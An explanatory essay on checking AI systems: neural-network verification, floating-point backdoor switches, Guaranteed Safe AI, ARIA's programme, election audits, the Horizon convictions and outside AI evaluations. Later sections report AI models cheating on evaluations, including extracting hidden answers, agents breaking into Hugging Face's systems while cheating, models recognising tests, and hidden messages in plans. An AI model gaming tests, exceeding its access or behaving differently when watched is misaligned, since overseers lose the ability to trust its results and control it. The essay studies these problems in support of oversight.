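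This statement is precise, but it covers less than people may want. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. The statement also allows only one kind of small change. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left is hardly noticeable to a person, but it may change many pixels by far more than ε.

Some other useful properties are just as easy to state. A bank could require that an applicant's score never fall when their income rises and everything else stays the same. A developer could require a network to answer at least 95% of a fixed list of questions correctly.

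"Honest" and "harmless" have no agreed formal definition. To formalise honesty, someone would have to define what a network believes in terms of its parameters, and when a sentence contradicts that belief. Harm is hard to formalise because it depends on what people do with an answer. A developer could instead require that a second network, trained to recognise harmful answers, give every answer a low score. That requirement is formal, but it is about the second network's scores, so a dangerous answer that wrongly got a low score would count as harmless. Companies mostly test for these qualities and don't try to prove them.

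### Interval bounds in a two-neuron network

A neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. This network has one input, x, two neurons, a and b, and an output, y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

Suppose the network labels an input x "safe" if its output y is above 0. We want to know whether changing x from 1.5 by up to 1 in either direction can alter the label. This means x can be anything from 0.5 to 2.5.

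The simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the network. The first neuron, a, lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and b lies between 0 and 1.5. The lowest possible y is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the highest is 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. Since −1 is below 0, the method can't prove that the label stays "safe".

In fact the label never changes. If x is below 1, then b is 0 and y equals x, which is at least 0.5. If x is 1 or more, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So the true range of y is 0.5 to 1. The interval method's bounds are sound but too loose to be useful. They are seven times as wide as the true range because the method combined the lowest a, which needs x = 0.5, with the highest b, which needs x = 2.5.

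The interval method's bounds usually get looser with depth. For example, two numbers u and v might each be known to within 1. One layer computes u + v and u − v, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives back u and v. (Large constants can keep every value positive, so that ReLU changes nothing.) The interval method bounds u + v and u − v to within 2 each, but it then treats them as unrelated, so it recovers u and v only to within 2. Each such pair of layers doubles the width of the bounds, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide.

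Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. In the two-neuron network, b is never above the straight line 0.75(x − 0.5) and meets it at both ends of the range. So y is at least x − 0.75(x − 0.5) = 0.25x + 0.375, which is never below 0.5, and the proof now succeeds. When straight-line bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem by whether a neuron's input is negative or positive, and bound each case separately. This always works eventually for ReLU networks if the arithmetic is exact, but n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2^n cases.

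Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay narrow. This selects for networks that pass the check, but it can't produce a false certificate by itself, because the bounds are valid for any parameters. Networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

### How far the tools reach

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won. This tool combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. The paper still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

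The networks in the competition vary widely in size, and the guarantees are generally stronger for the small ones. ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons per network. Verifiers can prove statements about whole regions of its inputs, such as every encounter in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The much larger VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million parameters. The questions about it concern particular photographs, and in the easiest questions only one pixel may change.

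Chatbots are larger still. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, says that even a very small model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what these tools can usefully verify. A proof of local robustness would also be of limited use for a chatbot, because people want to know much more than whether a slightly different prompt gets the same answer.

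The competition's scoring encourages caution. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. But nobody knows the right answers in advance. A tool that reports that a property is false has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers can run, while a tool that reports that a property is true doesn't have to supply a certificate. If the tool is wrong and no other tool finds a counterexample, it still gets its 10 points.

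### Verified networks and rounding errors

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. This is another way the network in the proof differs from the one that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than single precision keeps and is rounded to 2^24. The order of operations also matters. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders on different runs.

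Someone could use this sum as a switch by computing s = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and adding a harmful term, multiplied by 1 − s, to a network's output. In real arithmetic s is 1, so the harmful term disappears, and a verifier that assumes real numbers will correctly prove that the network is safe. On a phone that uses single precision, s is 0 and the harmful term takes full effect.

A verifier's guarantee can fail even when the network's developer is honest. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search method that finds images on which the guarantee fails because of rounding. It concludes that a verifier that doesn't model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

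For a network built in good faith and ordinary inputs, this is probably too harsh. Rounding errors are usually tiny in that case, and a proof with a comfortable margin still holds despite them. In the two-neuron example, y would have to be wrong by 0.5 before the label changed. A margin doesn't help against the switch, because whoever builds it can make the harmful term as large as they like. So anyone verifying a stranger's network needs a tool that models the device's exact arithmetic, including the order of operations. Alternatively, a network that calculates only with whole numbers avoids the rounding problem.

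The competition's organisers had trouble with rounding as well. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. An output that misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs very close to the boundary, the verdict can still depend on which software runs the network.

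### Whether understanding a network makes proofs shorter

None of these tools relies on an understanding of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such an understanding helps. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's parameters which algorithm it has learned. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each model, as high as possible and with as little calculation as possible.

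There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so it is feasible to run a model on every one. Doing so gives the model's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 inputs.

The researchers then studied one model closely. A transformer takes a weighted average of information from different positions in its input. In this model, a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The rest of the model copies whichever number got the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements on all 151 models showed the same pattern.

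This knowledge makes a shorter proof possible. Take the input 5, 9, 23, 12. Because the model works with a weighted average, the researchers could prove that it gets this input right if it gets certain simpler ones right, such as 5, 5, 23, 12 and 9, 9, 23, 12. It is therefore enough to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use more of the mechanism and avoid checking even all of those:

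| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof is about 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower, even though the models' actual accuracy is the same.

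The loss comes from the parts of the model that the researchers didn't understand, because the proof has to assume that those parts do as much damage as possible. The proof also loses accuracy as the interval method did, by combining worst cases that can't occur together. The technique missing from the last row reduces this problem. If two terms both depend on a number m, a proof that bounds them separately can use a different m for each. The technique first moves most of what depends on m into one term, so that the proof uses the same m for both. This helps only if the remaining part hardly varies, and the researchers knew where this was true because they had studied the mechanism.

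Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted the simplified description more closely. This is good evidence that an accurate description helps, because proof length can't explain the difference. The study is less broad than its 102 proof strategies make it sound, since 100 of them are combinations of options within one family. All the models in the main experiment also learned the same simple task.

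The most worrying result for larger networks came when the researchers tried to shorten the proof further by simplifying several parts of the model separately. Each simplification was nearly right, but they couldn't explain why the errors didn't add up, so the proof had to assume that they did. This made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand. The model had a single layer, while large language models have dozens.

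### Later work on explanations and proofs

Researchers have since used proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as different ways of shuffling five cards. Earlier papers had explained these networks in different ways. The new paper turns its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs, then compares how much accuracy each proof guarantees and how much calculation it needs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this kind of test because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple. A vague explanation won't produce a good bound. But the test measures how useful an explanation is for a proof, and a person might learn more from an explanation that gives a worse bound.

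*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses a gap in a well-known explanation of how a small transformer adds numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had treated one layer as a black box. One group had checked what that layer does by trying every input, which is impossible for larger problems. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of simple shapes.

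Verification can also help people find explanations. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, and test it on examples. A circuit that matches the full network on those examples may stop matching it after a tiny change to the input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits that provably match the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs.

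In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, makes the more radical proposal that explanations be written in a formal language that only an algorithm needs to read. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The algorithm would use it to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic. The usual method, running the network on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, works badly for rare events. If a million runs contain no catastrophe, the true rate could still easily be one in a million, which is far too high for a system that answers a billion questions a day. ARC wants estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computing.

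Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs need knowledge of the mechanism, but their result doesn't require a person to have that knowledge. If ARC succeeds, people could have well-founded estimates about a network that nobody understands. But an estimate is weaker than a proof, and the work is at an early stage. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, trained on simple tasks. Of three networks ARC has studied closely, it fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

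### Guaranteed safe AI

If a network is too large to verify, people can check what it proposes to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that can work this way. They have three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
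- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, often with a limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a tank whose contents must never exceed 50 °C. The tank is at 40 °C, and according to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by 2 to 4 degrees. If the AI system proposes two minutes of heating, the verifier accepts the plan because the tank can't get hotter than 48 °C. It rejects a three-minute plan, which might reach 52 °C, even if the heater would have raised the temperature to only 49 °C. The verifier doesn't use the AI system's parameters, so it doesn't matter how large the network is or whether anybody understands it.

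The guarantee depends on the heater adding 2 to 4 degrees a minute. If a faulty heater can add 6, the two-minute plan is dangerous, but the verifier will still accept it.

### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a reply to critics by Nora Ammann, who worked on the proposal. One critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that any such proof will be about a simplified and uncertain picture of the world rather than the world itself. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that part of its onboard system was free of certain design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have caused a crash. Hatfield-Dodds similarly thinks the proposal moves the problem elsewhere, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather work directly on what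 could go wrong and why.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. It only has to include everything that could happen, as the range of 2 to 4 degrees does for a heater that always adds 3. Engineers already treat many uncertain quantities this way. Using a range answers the complaint that nobody can predict the world precisely, but it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, because no proof can show that the range is wide enough. That still depends on measurements and on someone having thought of the faulty heater. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they disagree, but this helps only if the backup can act before the damage is done.

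In some systems the verifier can ensure this in advance, as long as the world model holds. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI system's whole plan is safe. In the tank, the backup might switch off the heater and start a cooling pump. This makes the proof much shorter but requires a trustworthy backup, which exists for a tank and is harder to imagine for an AI system that gives medical advice.

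Dickson also objects that supporters promise failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that a guarantee can be a proven upper limit on the chance of failure, such as a 1% chance that a part overheats. This is a fair reading of the 2024 proposal, which requires a quantitative guarantee, not certainty. Two other supporters, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, went further and proposed that every sequence made by a DNA synthesis machine should have to be proved safe for people.

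Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann suggests an easier specification. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it can't infect a person. This specification would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is still too hard in several ways. It cleverly avoids a huge simulation by being cautious, but it replaces "harmless" with "can't enter human cells", so a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

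A very capable AI system could also hide a message or a side effect in a plan that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that solves the problem. The system can then only give that plan or give none, so it has just one bit with which to influence anyone. Few practical problems have exactly one solution, so Ammann also suggests a weaker requirement that limits how much choice the system has.

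The hardest problem for the proposal is its scope. Ammann writes that it suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. That limit is sensible, but much of the argument for guarantees is based on general-purpose AI systems that talk to people and write whatever they are asked for. Proofs about electricity grids would usefully make the world harder to attack, but they wouldn't guarantee that the general-purpose systems themselves are safe.

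### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. The original plan was to show that AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier of this kind.

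The plan has since changed a good deal. Dalrymple stopped the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. The £18 million for that part went to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

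ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also reports that the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

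The revised plan, published in May 2026, gives two reasons for the change. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites the speed of AI progress and writes that timely international agreement on verifiers for powerful AI has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, and it ends in late 2027. Neither reason is an admission that the critics were right about physical systems. But a formal model can come closest to the real thing in software, so by moving towards software the programme has taken up the kind of problem its critics always considered suitable.

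The new plan still uses neural networks to control things like power grids. Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that such a network keeps a grid stable, and suggests training a second network to supply a certificate. This second network assigns a number to every state of the grid. If the number always falls until the grid reaches a stable state, the grid can't drift away from stability, much as the shrinking remainder shows that Euclid's method must stop. A checker has to reason about both networks at once to confirm that the number falls from every possible state, so both have to be small enough to verify.

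## Checks that outsiders cannot repeat

A tool that verifies a neural network needs the network's parameters, and the leading AI companies keep theirs secret. If one of them announced a proof about its newest model, nobody outside the company could rerun the checker. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the safety tests these companies report. Election officials and courts faced this problem long before AI companies did, and they handled it very differently.

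### Degrees of repeatability

Repeatability is the premise that somebody ran the check as reported and that a doubter can run it again. It is a matter of degree. A check is open if anyone can rerun it, as volunteers did in November 2026 with Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is restricted if only chosen people can rerun it, such as auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement. It is merely reported if outsiders know only what the organisation that ran it has published.

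| Check | Example | What a person relying on it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A Lean proof whose files are online | The checker and the computer. Someone who doesn't rerun the check also has to trust that others have, and that they would object if it failed |
| Restricted | Chosen evaluators test an unreleased AI model | The evaluators' skill and honesty, that the company showed them the right things, and that they were free to publish bad news |
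| Reported | A company publishes results from its own tests | The company's skill and honesty, including about tests it didn't publish |

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test. If the company runs 20 independent versions of the test, the model will pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company can then publish a pass and leave out the failures. An auditor with access to the test records would notice the failures, but someone who sees only the report would not.

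### Software independence

Hardly any voters could inspect the software in voting machines, and officials can't publish who voted for whom because the ballot is secret. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a standard that doesn't require anyone to inspect the software. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

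The standard allows the software to have bugs, even ones that change who wins, as long as such a change leaves evidence. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails, because if it records a vote for Alice as a vote for Bob, there is no other record to check against. A scanner that counts paper ballots meets the standard because people can count the ballots by hand. *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) gives optical scanning as an example, along with some systems that use cryptography instead of paper.

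People still have to inspect the paper ballots and guard them. Anyone who can swap the ballots in the storeroom can defeat the check without touching the software. Software independence therefore moves trust from the programmers to the people who keep the ballots. This is usually an improvement because rival parties can send observers to watch a locked room, which they can't do with a program counting votes.

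### Checking an election with 310 ballots

A full hand count is slow and expensive, and most elections don't need one. Stark (2023) defines a risk-limiting audit as a procedure that never changes a correct outcome and has a limited chance of leaving a wrong one in place. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit corrects a wrong outcome at least 95% of the time. The chance that an outcome which passes is wrong also depends on how often scanners get elections wrong, so it isn't necessarily 5%.

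The most efficient kind compares individual ballots:

1. The scanner produces a list of how it read each ballot, and officials fix this list before the audit starts.
2. Officials choose ballots at random by a method that nobody can predict, such as rolling dice in public.
3. People read each chosen ballot and compare it with the scanner's list.
4. If they find few enough errors, the outcome stands. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all.

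Suppose that 100,000 people voted and the scanner gave Alice 51,000 votes and Bob 49,000, a margin of 2,000. One misread ballot can distort the margin by at most two votes, by giving Alice a vote meant for Bob. So if Alice didn't win, the scanner must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total. The chance that a random ballot was read correctly is then at most 99%, and the chance that n random ballots were all read correctly is at most 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299 this falls below 5%.

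Auditors examine slightly more ballots than this, so that one or two innocent errors don't force a full count. In the Kaplan–Markov method, which *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* covers, the number of ballots needed when no errors appear is

n = ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − m/2γ) ≈ 2γ ln(1/α) / m,

where α is the risk limit, m is the margin as a share of the ballots, and γ is an allowance for errors, commonly 1.039. With m = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the exact expression gives 310 and the approximation 311.

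If the auditors find one blank ballot that the scanner counted for Alice, they need to check about 378 ballots in all. If they instead find a vote for Bob that the scanner counted for Alice, they need to check about 650. Without the allowance (γ = 1), a single error of the second kind would make a full count unavoidable. Election officials can do this calculation with *rlacalc*, an online calculator that uses the margin, the risk limit and the number of errors of each size.

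The sample size hardly depends on how many people voted, so about 310 ballots are enough for a city or a whole country. It depends heavily on the margin, and a margin of 0.2% requires about 3,100. It also depends on whether officials can find the ballot for each line of the list. In 2022, the American state of Georgia audited whole batches of ballots, and its staff counted more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark calculates that a method he developed would have needed about 1,300.

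This kind of audit works against a malicious program as well as a faulty one. The scanner must record its reading of every ballot before anyone knows which ballots the dice will pick, much as the prover in the graph game must answer a question that depends on a hidden coin toss. Nobody needs to understand the software, and a citizen who watches the dice and the comparison can follow the whole argument. The guarantee assumes that the paper shows what the voters wanted. This is almost automatic when voters mark their own ballots, but if a machine prints the ballots, voters have to read what it printed.

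### The Horizon convictions

Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, had no equivalent of the paper ballots. It calculated how much cash each branch should have, and the sub-postmaster who ran the branch counted how much there was. If the count was lower, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall. But a bug could also produce a shortfall. If Horizon recorded a £1,000 deposit twice, for instance, its total would include £1,000 that nobody had paid in. The sub-postmaster could recount the cash but could not rerun Horizon's calculation.

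A change in the law in 2000 made this worse. Until then, a court could accept a computer-produced document only if somebody first showed that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping the old rule, and the Post Office supported the change. The lawyer Paul Marshall traces the change to two mistaken beliefs, that users can see most computer errors and that users cause most of them.

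A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office, which was also the prosecutor, held the evidence. It knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have seen, and it didn't disclose them.

Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 wrongful convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) counts over 900 wrongful prosecutions, which probably includes cases that other public bodies brought. Many sub-postmasters went to prison, and many lost everything.

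In December 2019, the High Court ruled on a claim by Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters. The judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that the original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Courts then began to overturn the convictions, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

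Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but that isn't enough to support the presumption, because a prosecutor looks only at branches with a shortfall. Suppose one branch in 1,000 shows a shortfall because of theft and another one in 1,000 because of a bug. Horizon is then right about 99.9% of branches, but half of the shortfalls are false. A court needs to know what share of shortfalls are false, and it can't work that out from the system's general reliability.

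On 21 January 2025, the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the main difficulty is that having to prove every device in a case worked would slow prosecutors down. One possible solution is to treat ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, differently from figures that a program has calculated. The government doesn't appear to have announced a decision by late 2026, so the presumption still applies.

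The Ministry also points out that a new rule can't stop a party from misleading the court, and it blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. This is true, but the presumption made those failures far more damaging. If the Post Office had first had to show that Horizon worked, it could not have won just by keeping quiet about the bugs.

### What outside evaluators could see

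Until recently, AI companies' safety evaluations were mostly reported checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation in December 2025. Most outside evaluators could use a model only as ordinary customers do, by sending prompts and reading the answers. A few had earlier or deeper access, under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Companies took part voluntarily and often updated their systems afterwards without letting the evaluators retest them.

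Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit is worth:

| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months with one system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice |
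| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to every model | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

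Repeatability in the strict sense begins at AAL-2, where auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They also check the premise of match, which is that the model they test is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all advanced AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

They loosely estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. Leading AI companies can easily afford that, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

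METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was a restricted check. OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to the model, to a version without its usual safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task can take a person before the model's success rate falls to half. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 if it discarded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes.

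METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If it had published only one, readers could not have guessed how much that figure depended on a counting rule.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR writes that they were checking for confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and it therefore tells the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning is useful because the post would have looked much the same if OpenAI had been free to veto it and had liked what it read.

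### Evaluators inside the companies

Access is much less useful if investigators don't have time to read what they find. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that AI agents had to do much of the analysis. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

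According to The Decoder, METR then asked that future investigations go further by letting independent researchers run the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Only the chosen researchers could check the company's account this way.

That autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the accord is voluntary and gives the companies considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. The terms companies have since agreed with evaluators vary a good deal.

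Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

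OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

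Rivest and Wack's standard is useful for comparing these terms. Suppose a company has made a serious mistake that it hasn't noticed or would rather not mention. If the company chooses the documents and the interviewees, the mistake can change the evaluators' conclusion with no sign that anything is missing. If it must redact openly and the evaluators can protest, readers at least learn that there is a gap. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is clearly better in this respect, although a risk arising from a model's design could still go unnoticed.

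Evaluators with enough access have found vulnerabilities that a test of the model alone would not have revealed. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An earlier exercise at Anthropic had a similar result.

The companies still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them, as banks did with credit rating agencies. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding such work. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing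 against this kind of overlap. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test. The cars met the legal limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Anyone who repeated the laboratory test would have seen the cars pass again.

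A behavioural test of an AI model has the same weakness if the model can detect the test. Suppose a model behaves well when it detects a test and misbehaves otherwise. If it detects each of 100 independent tests with probability 99%, it passes them all with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it detects every test, it always passes, and more tests of the same kind reveal nothing.

Models have some of this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, so given one prompt of each kind, it scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

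A figure of 0.7 is far from perfect recognition, and the probe shows only that the model contains the information, not that it acts on it. Still, a model with even weak recognition could pass nearly every test if it misbehaved only when it was almost certain that the situation was real, although it would also miss most of its opportunities to misbehave.

Anthropic acknowledges, in a report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that its Claude Opus 4.6 model can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. Apollo Research tested an early version and, according to Ivanov, cited the model's awareness of tests as one reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers want. Apollo was right to withhold a verdict, because a test that found no problems would have been hard to interpret.

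*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would try to sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where they worked as research assistants at an AI company. It also examined whether the models could distinguish these scenarios from real work, which helps readers decide how much weight to give a finding that a model sabotaged nothing.

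METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because a developer that notices and reports cheating would probably notice something worse. If a later model cheated much less openly, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it. METR thinks evaluators can't distinguish these possibilities with tests before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

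A better design, based on the election audit, is to let the model do real work and choose afterwards which pieces to examine. The model can't behave differently on the sampled work, because nobody has drawn the sample yet. This requires reliable logs, and it catches only misbehaviour that leaves traces in them. It also conflicts with privacy, because most real work belongs to customers, and customer data is one of the things METR can't see at Anthropic. The companies' internal use of their models is easier to sample.

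### Why companies limit access, and what can be done

Companies have some good reasons for withholding what outsiders would need to repeat a check. An evaluator often needs a version of the model without safeguards, to find out what the model could do if somebody got around them. If a company released that version so that anyone could repeat the test, it would also release the dangerous abilities the test was meant to measure. Anthropic also writes that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors.

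Theft is also a concern. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and every evaluator with access is another possible target. METR reports that it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes nothing sensitive was obtained in either case.

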